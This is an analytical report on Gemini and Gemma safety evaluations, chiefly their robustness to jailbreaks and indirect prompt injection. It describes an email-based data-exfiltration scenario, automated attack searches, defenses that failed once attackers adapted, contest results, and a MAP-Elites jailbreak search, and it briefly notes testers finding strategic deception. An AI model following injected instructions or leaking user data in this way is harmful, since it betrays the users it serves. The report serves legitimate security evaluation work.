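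All five changes are tiny. If both models break the rules on about 10% of prompts and their results are statistically independent, distinguishing a 0.1-point difference from chance would take roughly 700,000 prompts per model. Google repeats its claim that the new model outperforms the old one across safety and tone, changing only the version numbers, even though two of the three safety scores got slightly worse. Elsewhere in the card, it describes the results as consistent with those for Gemini 3 Pro, which fits the scores better.

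The flat content safety scores are still useful, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro probably have more in common than most pairs of models that Google compares. The newer model was clearly more capable. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks scored against a human solution, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. Whatever Google did to improve the model didn't measurably change its content safety. Google doesn't specify which training stages it changed, so we can't tell from this comparison what effect RL had.

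The Gemini 3.1 Pro model card does not report whether the model is easier or harder to jailbreak than Gemini 3 Pro. For risks, it refers readers to the earlier statement that Gemini 3 Pro was harder to jailbreak than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The Flash cards form a longer chain of references. For the evaluation approach, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* refers readers to *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, which refers them to *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. The chain continues through the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* and ends at the card for Gemini 3 Flash. Google seems to have reused text without always updating it, since one sentence in the 3.8 card still calls the model 3.7 Flash.

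Not repeating a description of the methods is reasonable if they haven't changed, but Google notes in both Pro cards that it keeps refining its automated tests and that the new results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. Readers therefore can't add up the changes from one generation to the next. On text, Google reported +8.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash against 2.0 Flash, −3.1% for 3 Flash against 2.5 Flash, and −3.9% for 3.5 Flash against 3 Flash. Adding these would put 3.5 Flash 1.7 points above 2.0 Flash, but the sum means very little if the test changed along the way.

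Under known limitations in the Gemini 3.6 Flash model card, Google DeepMind writes that it is "continually working to improve jailbreak resistance" and has recently strengthened its frontier-safety mitigations. The cards for 3.7 and 3.8 Flash use the same words, so it is unclear whether "recently" refers to one round of work or several.

Google also added this line to a later version of the *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* card. Google may have strengthened the filters around the model after releasing it, since filters are easier to change at that stage than the model's training. The addition could also be a routine text update. Either way, readers can't tell from the line whether the model itself learned to resist more attacks.

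### Capability in the Gemini 3 Pro safety report

A second document for Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), is organized around critical capability levels (CCLs), at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Below each CCL is an alert threshold, used to flag when a model may be getting close. Gemini 3 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but reached no CCL.

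In Google's cyberattack tests, the model worked as an agent that could run commands, write scripts and search the web. It had 10 to 200 attempts at each challenge, and Google counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in the existing set, up from 6 for the 2.5 models. It solved none of 13 new challenges that simulated whole attacks from start to finish, and Google concluded from those results that the model was still below the critical capability level (CCL).

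These capability tests measure how much the model could help an attacker, not how often an attacker can get that help despite the model's training to refuse, as a robustness test would. Refusals can interfere with a capability test by hiding what the model can do. A model may also look safe in such a test because it lacks the relevant knowledge, even though its refusals could be easy to get around.

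In tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, experts worked through attack scenarios stage by stage and tried to get information that would help an attacker more than a web search would. The experts evidently got answers, and Google attributes the low risk mainly to the quality of those answers. The answers on chemical, biological and radiological weapons lacked detail and correct step-by-step instructions. Those on nuclear weapons were generally accurate and actionable, but contained little that wasn't already on the web.

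This kind of reassurance weakens as models improve. In November 2025, Google described Gemini 3 Pro's information on these weapons as "accurate and occasionally actionable". Three months later, Google DeepMind called the information from Gemini 3.1 Pro, in its Deep Think reasoning mode, "highly accurate and actionable", though not novel or detailed enough at critical stages to reach the CCL. Once a model can provide dangerous information, its safety depends on refusals and filters, which these tests don't measure.

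One outside test in the Gemini 3 Pro report came closer to measuring refusals. Testers sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, with an emphasis on how malicious actors might use it. They judged the answers with their own classifier, which subject-matter experts had validated, and found a low rate of overtly harmful responses. Google doesn't publish the rate, although the test was large enough to measure a 1% rate to within a tenth of a percentage point. Google also doesn't specify how many of the prompts, if any, were jailbreaks.

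In an addendum, Google DeepMind says it used both SFT and RL to train the reasoning that Gemini 3 Pro produces before it answers. Other reasoning models wrote the example reasoning for SFT. In RL, Google penalized length to make the reasoning efficient, but with minor exceptions it computed the other rewards without looking at the reasoning. If the safety rewards worked this way too, the model was rewarded for recognizing a disguised request only when that led to a better answer. It could then develop its own way of recognizing harm, which might help with unfamiliar attacks, but Google wouldn't have been directly rewarding it for reasoning about the harm.

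### Unnamed outside testers

Outside confirmation would give Google's internal findings more weight. Google DeepMind reports that independent specialist groups tested Gemini 3 Pro with their own methods, but for most of this work it calls them only "third party evaluator(s)". It names Panoplia Laboratories, which ran a laboratory trial on how much AI helps novices with a biological threat scenario, but that trial included Gemini 2.5 Pro, not Gemini 3 Pro.

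In the review *Gemini 3*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the safety report "highly frustrating to read" because Google had withheld key information or made it hard to understand. He did not think that Gemini 3 posed a frontier safety problem. A commenter on the review credited Google with publishing safety results on time, but asked why it had not named the outside testers. The commenter hoped that they included government AI security institutes but saw no way to check, and argued that publicly named testers could at least confirm the basic facts on release day. The AI Agent Index, a university database of AI agents, records a similar omission for the Gemini app, where Google doesn't name the external raters who do red teaming.

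This criticism is fair. A named tester can answer questions about what it did, such as whether the filters were on and how many attempts each attack had. For example, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had breached systems during tests by the company Irregular. The four developers disclosed this separately, Google last, while Irregular said that the breaches were a single issue and that it had told all four in late July. Because the tester was known, the public could compare its account with the developers' accounts.

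The outside testers' anonymity doesn't make their findings wrong, and Google published some unflattering ones. The testers rated the potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as moderate, the second of four levels, and found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. However, they tested an earlier version of the model. Google says its own evaluations showed no material change in capability between that version and the final one, but robustness to jailbreaks can change even if capability doesn't.

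### Safeguard tests for Gemini 4 Argon

Google first released Gemini 4 Argon to vetted cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program, as Kovacs (2026) reported on 1 October 2026 in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. Google opened the model to subscribers and developers on 13 October.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers capability and safeguards separately. One part assesses how much the model could help with weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, as the Gemini 3 Pro report did. Another describes two kinds of tests of the safeguards against misuse. Google ran coverage evaluations for cybersecurity and CBRN weapons. It also evaluated adversarial robustness for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological harm, using a method that considers both the severity of jailbreaks and robustness to them.

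Coverage usually means whether safeguards respond to the full range of requests they are supposed to stop. Robustness means whether they still work when someone tries to get past them. A system could have excellent coverage but poor robustness if, for example, it stopped every plainly worded request for weapon instructions but missed disguised versions. Only robustness tests show how well safeguards resist jailbreaks, and they show this for unseen attacks only if the testers used kinds of attack that were new to the safeguards.

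Severity matters because two models with the same attack success rate could differ greatly in risk. The rate counts a jailbreak that gets a vague paragraph about a toxin the same as one that gets complete instructions, although only the second gives an attacker much help. Severity can also depend on how widely a jailbreak works. A universal jailbreak, which works across many harmful requests with little or no change, is more serious than a trick that works once.

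Measuring safeguards fits how Google now assesses risk. Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind assesses a model's inherent risk, applies mitigations, assesses the residual risk, and then decides whether that risk is acceptable. Inherent risk depends largely on what the model can do, but residual risk also depends on how well the safeguards work. For a model as capable as Gemini 4 Argon, a developer can't estimate residual risk without testing how robust the safeguards are.

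Dragan and Popa (2026) presented Google's approach in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* on the day of the general release. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, an Italian news report based on their post, says that in Google's internal evaluations the model refused dangerous requests, such as requests for code that exploits a security flaw or for help making biological weapons. It also says that Google blocks more CBRN prompts than it did with earlier models. It gives no rate for either result.

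The refusals probably reflect the model's training, but the rise in blocked prompts could come from better training, a stricter filter or both. Some of the additional blocked prompts could also be harmless questions about chemistry or biology, and readers would need the rate of unjustified blocks to rule that out.

According to Punto Informatico, Google also gave Argon three layers of real-time protection against jailbreaks. The first analyzes the request and the context of the conversation. The second uses internal components to detect harmful inputs that look innocent. These components may be probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The third continuously monitors the model's reasoning and interrupts the conversation if it becomes problematic.

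A disguised request might get past the first two layers and the model's own refusal training, but then the third layer might cut off the conversation while the model is still reasoning. A low attack success rate against the complete system would therefore not show how well the model's training works on its own.

The Fairwind Program might make it possible to test the model separately from these layers, depending on what "guardrail-free" means. The term could mean that users get the same trained model with fewer filters, in which case Google could run the same attacks on both versions and measure how many training alone stops. It could also mean that users get a model trained differently, in which case the comparison would again mix the effects of training and filters.

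Compared with what Google published in 2025, the Gemini 4 report adds tests aimed specifically at safeguards in the areas where misuse could do the most damage. The earlier ART figures covered dangerous content in general and counted violations without grading their severity. But neither the figures in the Gemini 3 cards nor the Gemini 4 results that Punto Informatico describes compare the same model before and after RL. Better robustness in Argon could therefore come from RL, more safety data, a more capable model's better understanding of disguised requests, or the protective layers around the model.

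Punto Informatico reports only one attack rate, and it is for a different threat. In Google's tests, Argon followed instructions hidden in web pages, code or emails in 0.7% of cases.

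## Training Gemini to resist instructions hidden in retrieved data

Google has published more detailed evidence on indirect prompt injection than on jailbreaks. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction in an email, web page or document that the model reads while doing a job for somebody else. The user is the victim, rather than the attacker as in a jailbreak. A May 2025 white paper by Shi and colleagues is the company's most detailed public study of how Gemini holds up when attackers adapt.

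A model should refuse a jailbreak. But if a user asks for an inbox summary and one email contains a hidden instruction, the model should ignore the instruction and finish the summary, because the user asked for nothing harmful. The model also can't recognize an injection by its content alone, because "forward this to my accountant" is a normal request from the user and a dangerous one in a stranger's email. Success against injections therefore doesn't show that a model will refuse disguised requests for weapon instructions. In both cases, though, developers train on the attacks they have and hope the model will also resist new ones.

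### The email test

In the test scenario, a user's conversation with Gemini contains private information, such as a passport number, and the user then asks for a summary of the latest email. An attacker wrote that email and hid in it an instruction to send the private information to an outside address. Gemini can send emails by making a function call, a structured request that the software around the model carries out. The attack succeeds if Gemini makes a call that leaks the information.

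The attacker controls only the email. They can't edit the user's request or read the conversation, so they don't know what private information it contains, but they can refine the email before sending it. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes how an attacker develops a successful injection by repeatedly observing the model's response and adjusting the text. Google automated this process and made its attacks as strong as it could, reasoning that weak attacks reveal little about how vulnerable a system is.

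The attacker's aim can be written as an optimization problem. Let *a* be the hidden text, *q* the user's request and *h* the conversation so far, including the private data. *P* is the range of requests and conversations that the attacker might run into, and *M* is the model. The attacker looks for

$$\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{(q,h)\sim P}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{M(q,h,a)\ \text{sends the private data in } h \text{ to the attacker}\}\Big]$$

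The bracket equals 1 if the attack works and 0 if it doesn't, so its average is the attack success rate (ASR). The attacker wants one text that works as often as possible across users whose requests and secrets they can't see. This is harder than fooling the model once, but more useful because the attacker can send the same email to thousands of people.

Nobody can compute that average exactly, so the tester estimates it from a sample of scenarios. The tester searches for a good *a* on one set of scenarios, then scores the result on a separate set. Using the same set for both would overstate how well the attack works. For example, a text that asks for a passport number by its first three digits might work perfectly on the conversation it was tuned to and fail on every other.

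Chance produces the same exaggeration even when no text is tailored to one victim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search tries 1,000 candidate texts on 20 scenarios, and each text has a true success rate of 10%. If the results are independent, there is about a 90% chance that at least one text will succeed in seven or more scenarios. The tester would pick that text and report an ASR of 35% or higher, but its ASR on new scenarios would be about 10%.

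Held-out scenarios correct for this exaggeration, but the attack itself may still be of a kind that the model met in training.

### Gemini 2.0 without defenses

Shi and colleagues used four automated search methods, called Actor Critic, Beam Search, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) and Linear Generation. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 gives results for the first three on 500 held-out scenarios. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had no special training against these attacks, Actor Critic succeeded in 68.0% of scenarios and Beam Search in 67.2%. TAP succeeded in 98.4%, which means its best text got private information out of the model in 492 of 500 conversations.

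The smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite did better against two of the three methods, with rates of 52.0% for Actor Critic, 75.4% for Beam Search and 64.8% for TAP. A weaker model may sometimes be safer here because it is worse at following instructions, including the attacker's. To leak a passport number, the model has to find it in the conversation, put it into a correctly formed function call and send it to the right address, and a less capable model is more likely to get one of these steps wrong.

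### Defenses that worked until the attacker adapted

Before training the model itself, the researchers tried defenses that leave its weights alone. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), a post that accompanied the white paper, lists six:

- In-context learning puts examples of injections, and of the right way to handle them, into the prompt.
- Spotlighting marks the retrieved text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions.
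- Paraphrasing rewrites the retrieved text, which can break an attack that depends on exact wording.
- A classifier, separate from the main model, looks for injections.
- Self-reflection has the model check its own answer for signs of manipulation.
- A perplexity filter flags text that a language model finds improbable, as machine-optimized strings often are.

These methods cut the attack success rate significantly against static attacks. The researchers then adapted the attacks to each defense. Spotlighting and self-reflection, which had been among the successful defenses, became much less effective. Google DeepMind concludes that testing only against static attacks gives "a false sense of security".

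There is a simple mathematical reason to expect this. Write *A*(*a*, *M*) for the success rate of text *a* against model *M*, and *M*+*D* for the model with defense *D* around it. A static test takes a text *a*₀ that was tuned to beat *M* and tries it on *M*+*D*. An adaptive attacker can choose any text, including *a*₀, so

$$\max_a A(a, M{+}D)\;\ge\; A(a_0, M{+}D)$$

The static result is a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve, and the true figure may be much higher. For example, a perplexity filter could stop every garbled string in a static test, but an attacker who knows about the filter can limit the search to text that reads like normal English.

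The inequality also applies to adaptive tests, since no automated search is sure to find the most effective attack text. Every ASR in this area is therefore a lower bound on the model's vulnerability. When researchers attack the same model with several methods, the highest ASR is the best available estimate of that vulnerability, and a low ASR for one method may mean only that its search missed more effective text.

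### Gemini 2.5 after adversarial fine-tuning

Google trained Gemini 2.5 itself to resist injections. It used automated red teaming (ART), aimed at private data instead of harmful content, to generate injections that worked in realistic scenarios. It then fine-tuned Gemini on a large set of these scenarios to ignore the injected instruction and answer the user's original request. According to Google DeepMind, this significantly lowered the attack success rate with little effect on performance in normal tasks. The researchers then tested the new models with adaptive attacks instead of reusing injections tuned to Gemini 2.0.

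The technical report gives these success rates, where lower is better for the user:

| Attack method | 2.0 Flash-Lite | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 52.0% | 68.0% | 40.8% | 61.4% |
| Beam Search | 75.4% | 67.2% | 4.2% | 63.8% |
| TAP | 64.8% | 98.4% | 53.6% | 30.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted all three methods better than 2.0 Flash did. Beam Search's success rate fell from 67.2% to 4.2%, and TAP's fell from 98.4% to 53.6%. The TAP figures are the fairest summary of Flash's progress, because an attacker can use whichever method works best. The larger drop for Beam Search shows only that this one method largely stopped working.

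The evidence of improvement is weaker for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Compared with 2.0 Flash, its attack success rate fell by 67.6 points for TAP, but by only 6.6 for Actor Critic and 3.4 for Beam Search. Each rate is based on 500 scenarios, so the 3.4-point drop could be due to chance. The table contains no earlier Pro model, so the comparison is also between models of different sizes. Pro's greater ability to carry out instructions of any kind may hide some real improvement.

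The rates are also uncertain because they depend partly on luck in the search. Testing a text on 500 scenarios measures how well that text works to within about four points, but it doesn't show how much the result would change if the search ran again and found a different text. If each rate in the table comes from one search, or from the best of a few, a second run against 2.5 Flash could easily give something other than 4.2%.

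Gemini 2.5 Pro became much harder to attack by one method but barely harder by the other two. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model of the same generation, improved most against the method where Pro improved least. A model that had learned the general rule, never to follow instructions in retrieved text, should have become harder to attack by every method. The most likely explanation is that the models learned to resist some kinds of injected text and not others.

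### Imitation or reinforcement learning

Google DeepMind describes fine-tuning Gemini on a dataset that pairs each scenario with a correct, safe response, which is supervised learning. It doesn't mention a reward signal or comparisons of the model's own answers, which would indicate reinforcement learning (RL). The finished Gemini 2.5 models also went through RL, and Google could have included injection scenarios in that stage, but it doesn't attribute the improvement in security to RL.

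The study therefore provides little evidence about whether RL generalizes. The gains may have come from the adversarial fine-tuning, which trains the model by imitation. Other changes between Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 may have caused part of them, but RL is only one of several candidates, so these rates don't prove that RL made Gemini robust.

The attacks are also closer to familiar ones than to unseen ones. Their texts were new, because the searches ran again on the new models, but ART also produced the training examples, and in its post, Google doesn't identify any attack method that it kept out of training for the test. In the four-number comparison, the table mostly measures *S*, the success rate of familiar kinds of attack, before and after a new generation of model. If so, Pro's results are more worrying, because a model should do best against the kinds of attack it trained on.

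The researchers already have most of what they need for a better experiment. They could train on injections from three of their four search methods and attack with the fourth, repeating this until each method has been held out once. Doing this with both SFT and RL, on the same scenarios, would fill all four cells of the comparison for this threat. The results would still need careful interpretation, because different search methods can produce similar injections, so attacks from the held-out method may not be new to the model.

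### "Most secure" and not secure

Shi and colleagues write that adversarial training improves resilience to known attacks, but that they can't claim true robustness. They also warn that more capable models aren't always more secure. The table supports this, since Pro, the stronger of the two 2.5 models, did worse than Flash against Actor Critic and Beam Search.

In the post's headline claim, Google DeepMind more confidently calls Gemini 2.5 "our most secure model family to date". The table mostly supports this as a comparison with Google's own earlier models, since the most successful method against each 2.5 model succeeded less often than the most successful method against either 2.0 model. But under attack, the family could still leak private data in 63.8% of scenarios, a figure that the post omits and that readers would not guess from the headline.

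In the post, Google DeepMind writes that no model is completely immune and that determined attackers might find new weaknesses, so the goal is to make attacks harder and more expensive. That is a reasonable goal, but it is different from stopping them. It also suggests that the time or money an attacker must spend to reach a given success rate would be a better measure than the ASR. A defense that left the rate at 60% but made it a hundred times more expensive to reach would be valuable, yet a table of success rates would not show the improvement.

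Google doesn't rely on training alone. *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* lists five other defenses in the Gemini product. Classifiers look for injections in the data. Extra instructions remind the model to keep to the user's task. The software cleans up formatting and removes suspicious links that could carry data out. Gemini asks users to confirm certain actions, and it notifies them when it has dealt with a threat. The confirmation step is valuable because it doesn't depend on the model noticing the attack. A user who asked for a summary and sees a request to approve an outgoing email has a chance to stop the attack, even if the hidden text fooled Gemini.

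Google also continually searches for new attacks, through its own red teams and outside programs, and catalogs what they find to update its defenses. A later model's better score against an old attack may therefore be weak evidence of generalization.

### A public contest

Attackers outside Google who use their own ideas instead of Google's search methods better approximate an unseen threat. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, ran a public contest for such attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports that the contest's 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer.

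An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign that anything had gone wrong. All 13 models failed at least some of the time. Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5% of attempts, and least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%.

So the model from the family Google called its most secure ranked last of 13 in the contest. This is consistent with Google's claim, which compared Gemini with earlier Gemini models, whereas the contest compared it with competitors' models. The contest's comparison is more useful to a company choosing a model to read its email.

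The contest's 8.5% success rate isn't directly comparable to the 61.4% and 63.8% in Google's own tests, because they measure different things. Google's searches refined a text first and then measured how often the final version worked. The contest counted every attempt, including first drafts, and also required concealment. A person who fails eleven times before finding a text that works has a success rate of only about 8%, even though they now have a working attack.

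*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that participants kept breaking the models at a roughly constant rate over the three weeks. This may mean the models were vulnerable to more than a handful of tricks, since otherwise successes might have become rarer as participants got through the organizers' scenarios. But the constant rate could also come from people reusing attacks that worked. Some did reuse them, and one template, with minimal changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

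The organizers also reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while attacks that had worked on weaker models rarely succeeded on stronger ones. Developers therefore have reason to test with attacks that have already beaten the most robust model available, even if another company made it, because attacks collected from easier targets would make almost any good model look safe.

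Gemini 3 Pro did much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro in these reruns. This is encouraging, but a rerun replays a fixed collection of texts, so it is closer to a static test than to a live contest. By the inequality above, its result is a lower bound on how well people could do if they attacked Gemini 3 Pro directly.

Dziemian found that capability and robustness were weakly correlated at best across the 13 models, and that model family predicted robustness far better. Anthropic's larger models were safer, with attack success rates of 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Google's table shows no such order for Gemini 2.5. Dziemian infers that the training recipe matters more than benchmark scores. That seems right, but a recipe includes SFT, RL, data and much else, and the contest can't separate their effects.

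### Gemini 4

Gemini 4 Argon followed hidden instructions in 0.7% of cases, according to Google, far below any rate in the 2025 table. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the 2025 tests counted leaks of private data through email, while Argon's figure also covers web pages and code. The meaning of Argon's result also depends heavily on whether the attacks were adapted to Argon and which safeguards were running. A 0.7% rate against attacks refined thousands of times would be much stronger evidence of resistance than the same rate against a fixed set of old injections. Even at this rate, if 10,000 users each encountered one such attack, about 70 of their agents would follow the hidden instructions.

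Argon's rate was higher on *FrontierBreach*, an outside benchmark from PromptArmor, a company that sells AI security. The benchmark inserts attacks into long professional tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio. The attacks are modeled on ones PromptArmor's researchers have discovered in the real world, and the attacker's goals include stealing data and installing ransomware.

| Model | ASR in PromptArmor's test | 95% interval |
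|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 22.4% | ±5.9 points |

The two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rates of the 22 models on the leaderboard, and Grok 4.5 has the highest, at 91.4%. Google placed last in Gray Swan's contest and is first on this leaderboard, though the tests and most of the competitors are different.

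The order of Carbon and Argon at the top of the ranking is uncertain. The published rates all fit a total of 210 runs per model, which would be 42 test cases run five times each. If so, attacks succeeded five times against Carbon and nine times against Argon, and the confidence intervals for those rates overlap widely. Repeated runs of one test case also aren't independent, so all five successes against Carbon could come from the same case. The gap between Argon and Gemini 3.6 Flash is probably too large to be due to chance, but Flash models are smaller and cheaper, so the gap doesn't measure progress between generations.

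PromptArmor says that FrontierBreach is the only benchmark it knows of in which any attack succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. It argues that other benchmarks rely on outdated attacks that no longer work on leading models. If so, a score of zero on one of them would be weak evidence of security, for the reason that Shi and colleagues gave in 2025. PromptArmor's own attacks will also become outdated. They have the advantage of coming from outside Google, but they appear to be the same for every model, so an attacker who targeted Argon or Carbon specifically might well do better.

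Gray Swan tries to slow this aging by keeping its test items private, so that they stay out of training data, and by collecting new attacks through public contests in which participants don't know which model they are attacking. Its public record of test results, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, includes a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, which had reached version 2.0 by December 2026. Gray Swan has also published reports on three Gemini 4 models, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon.

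Keeping test items private protects a benchmark against memorization, but less well against training on similar attacks. After the 2026 contest, Gray Swan gave participating developers the attacks that had worked on their own models, to train defenses, and held back another portion for future tests. The held-back attacks come from the same people, scenarios and weeks as the shared ones. A developer that trains on the attacks it received should also improve on the held-back ones, much as Google's models could improve on assurance prompts drawn from the same pool as their development prompts. New contests with new scenarios and participants are a better test of whether a model has learned to resist more than the previous contest's attacks.

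## The Gemma reports and an outside test of four generations

Because Gemma's weights are public, outsiders can download a model from 2024 and one from 2026 and attack both in the same way. For every generation, Google releases the pretrained model and an instruction-tuned version, which is the production model after all training stages, but not the model after SFT alone. Outsiders can therefore measure the combined effect of all training after pretraining, but not how much of it came from RL.

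### Win rates for Gemma 1 and Gemma 2

The first Gemma models had 2 billion and 7 billion parameters (another word for weights). According to the Gemma Team's *Gemma* (2024), Google trained them by SFT on English prompts and answers, some written by people and some by models, and then by RL. For the RL reward, people compared pairs of answers to the same prompt, and Google fitted a reward model *R* to their choices with the Bradley–Terry formula:

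$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2))}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that people will choose each one half the time. If one score is higher by 1, it predicts that people will choose that answer 73% of the time. The reward model learns the scores that best fit people's choices, so a harmful answer gets a low score only if people preferred other answers to ones like it. If none of the pairs involved a disguised request, the reward model has learned nothing directly about disguises.

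Google's main safety figure for these models is a win rate. Raters compared Gemma's answers with those of Mistral 7B, another company's open model, on about 400 held-out prompts meant to test "basic safety protocols". With ties counted as half a win, the larger Gemma model won 63.5% of the comparisons and the smaller one 60.1%. A win rate ranks two models but doesn't show how often either one gives a harmful answer. Two models that both explained how to make a weapon could still score 63.5% and 36.5% if raters preferred one model's tone more often.

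Google also published scores on public benchmarks, mostly for toxicity, social bias and truthfulness. None of its safety figures measures resistance to jailbreaks. Google red-teamed the models internally but did not publish a success rate, and it listed robustness to adversarial input among the problems that needed more research.

*Gemma 2* (2024) reports that a larger model wrote most of the SFT answers and that the reward model was about ten times the size of the model it trained. Google then averaged the weights of the models from after each phase. If that average includes the SFT model, the released Gemma 2 blends weights from before and after RL, and comparing it with the SFT-only version would understate or blur the effect of RL.

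Raters compared the Gemma models' answers to safety prompts with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Gemma 2 won 55% to 57.8% of the time, depending on its size, and the older 7-billion-parameter model won 42.8%. On the RealToxicity benchmark, where lower is better, the older model scored 8.04 and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 8.25. The two tests evidently measure different things, since Gemma 2 did better with raters but no better on the toxicity benchmark.

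Google also tested Gemma 2 on a large number of synthetic adversarial queries, and people labeled the answers. It reports a "significantly lower" violation rate, particularly for child safety, but doesn't give the rate. A query can be adversarial simply because it asks for something harmful, and Google doesn't say whether any of these queries disguised the request, as a jailbreak does.

### Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 without violation rates

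The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a change in Google's training recipe. The first stage relied on distillation, in which a small model learns to match the probabilities that a larger, already instruction-tuned model assigns to each possible next token. The RL stage then used rewards from reward models trained on human feedback, from running the model's code, and from checking its answers to math problems. Google wanted to improve helpfulness, reasoning and several other abilities "while minimizing model harmfulness", but it doesn't report how much weight it gave harmlessness.

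Distillation makes it hard to separate the effects of imitation from those of RL. If the larger model learned to refuse through RL, the smaller one may learn to refuse by imitating the larger one. Someone comparing Gemma 3 before and after its own RL stage would then attribute those refusals to imitation.

Google repeated the test with synthetic adversarial queries and called Gemma 3's violation rate "significantly low", but gave no figure. It also ran fewer safety tests than before, reasoning that a thorough evaluation of a more capable model often gives enough assurance about less capable ones. This makes sense for dangerous knowledge, which a small model is unlikely to have if a larger one lacks it, but less so for refusals, because a small model may be easier to fool.

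Gemma 4 comes in five sizes, from 2.3 billion to 31 billion parameters. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), its post-training was similar to Gemma 3's, apart from a new thinking mode in which the model reasons before it answers. Google reports "major improvements" in every category of content safety over earlier Gemma models, "minimal policy violations" and few unjustified refusals. It tested the models without safety filters, so the results reflect the models' own behavior. Google published Gemma 4's scores on more than twenty capability benchmarks but no violation rates.

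Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, makes the same claims in nearly the same words. It says Gemma 4 goes through the same safety evaluations as Gemini. For Gemini, though, Google at least publishes how much each violation rate changed from one model to the next.

| Generation | Published safety figures | Results on adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | Win rates against Mistral 7B; toxicity, bias and truthfulness benchmarks | Internal red teaming, no rate |
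| Gemma 2 | Win rates against GPT-4o; similar benchmarks | Violations "significantly lower", no rate |
| Gemma 3 | None for content safety | Violations "significantly low", no rate |
| Gemma 4 | None for content safety | No separate adversarial result |

Google thus published fewer safety figures as the models became more capable. None of the four reports compares a model's safety before and after RL.

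### A search for many kinds of jailbreak

*Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs* (Mitra, 2026) reports attacks on one instruction-tuned model from each Gemma generation: Gemma 1 (7 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 billion), Gemma 3 (12 billion) and Gemma 4 (31 billion). "Non-monotonic" means that safety didn't improve steadily from one generation to the next. Mitra, who leads research at the company Rota Labs, posted the study in June 2026 and corrected it heavily in November.

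The attacks came from an evolutionary search called MAP-Elites, which sorts attacks into a grid by type and looks for the best one in each cell. A search for the single best attack may end up with many variations on one trick. Mitra's grid has three dimensions: the attacker's strategy (six options, such as role-play or claiming authority), how the attacker encodes the text (six options, including plain English), and the category of harm. Each harm category therefore has 36 cells. The harmful requests came from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 requests in seven categories.

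In each round, the program altered or combined attacks to produce 50 new ones and sent them to the model. A second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, judged whether each answer was a refusal, whether it contained harmful content and whether it was relevant to the request. The program used these three judgments to calculate a score between 0, for a refusal, and 1, for an answer that was both harmful and relevant. It put a new attack in its cell of the grid if the cell was empty or held a lower-scoring one. After 200 rounds, or about 10,000 attempts, the grid held the best attack found of each kind.

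Mitra ran the search three times on each model with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the program's random choices. Using several seeds matters because an early lucky find can influence the rest of a search. The twelve searches took about four hours each, and the whole study took about 60 hours on two graphics processors, which is little enough computing for many outside researchers to repeat it.

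The attack success rate (ASR) in this study is the share of attacks in the finished grid that drew harmful content from the model, not the share of all attempts that succeeded. An ASR of 12% means that, after many failed attempts, the search ended with a working attack in about one cell in eight. A real attacker needs only one working attack, and at that rate a single search would produce about 30 if all 252 cells were full.

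### Gemma 3 did worst

For comparison, Mitra also sent each model the 400 HarmBench requests unchanged, with no search. The table gives both sets of results as corrected in November.

| Model | ASR of plain requests | ASR after the search | Added by the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1, 7 billion | 5.2% | 21.3% | 16.1 points |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 5.2% | 19.0% | 13.8 points |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 11.3% | 33.7% | 22.4 points |
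| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 4.6% | 12.3% | 7.7 points |

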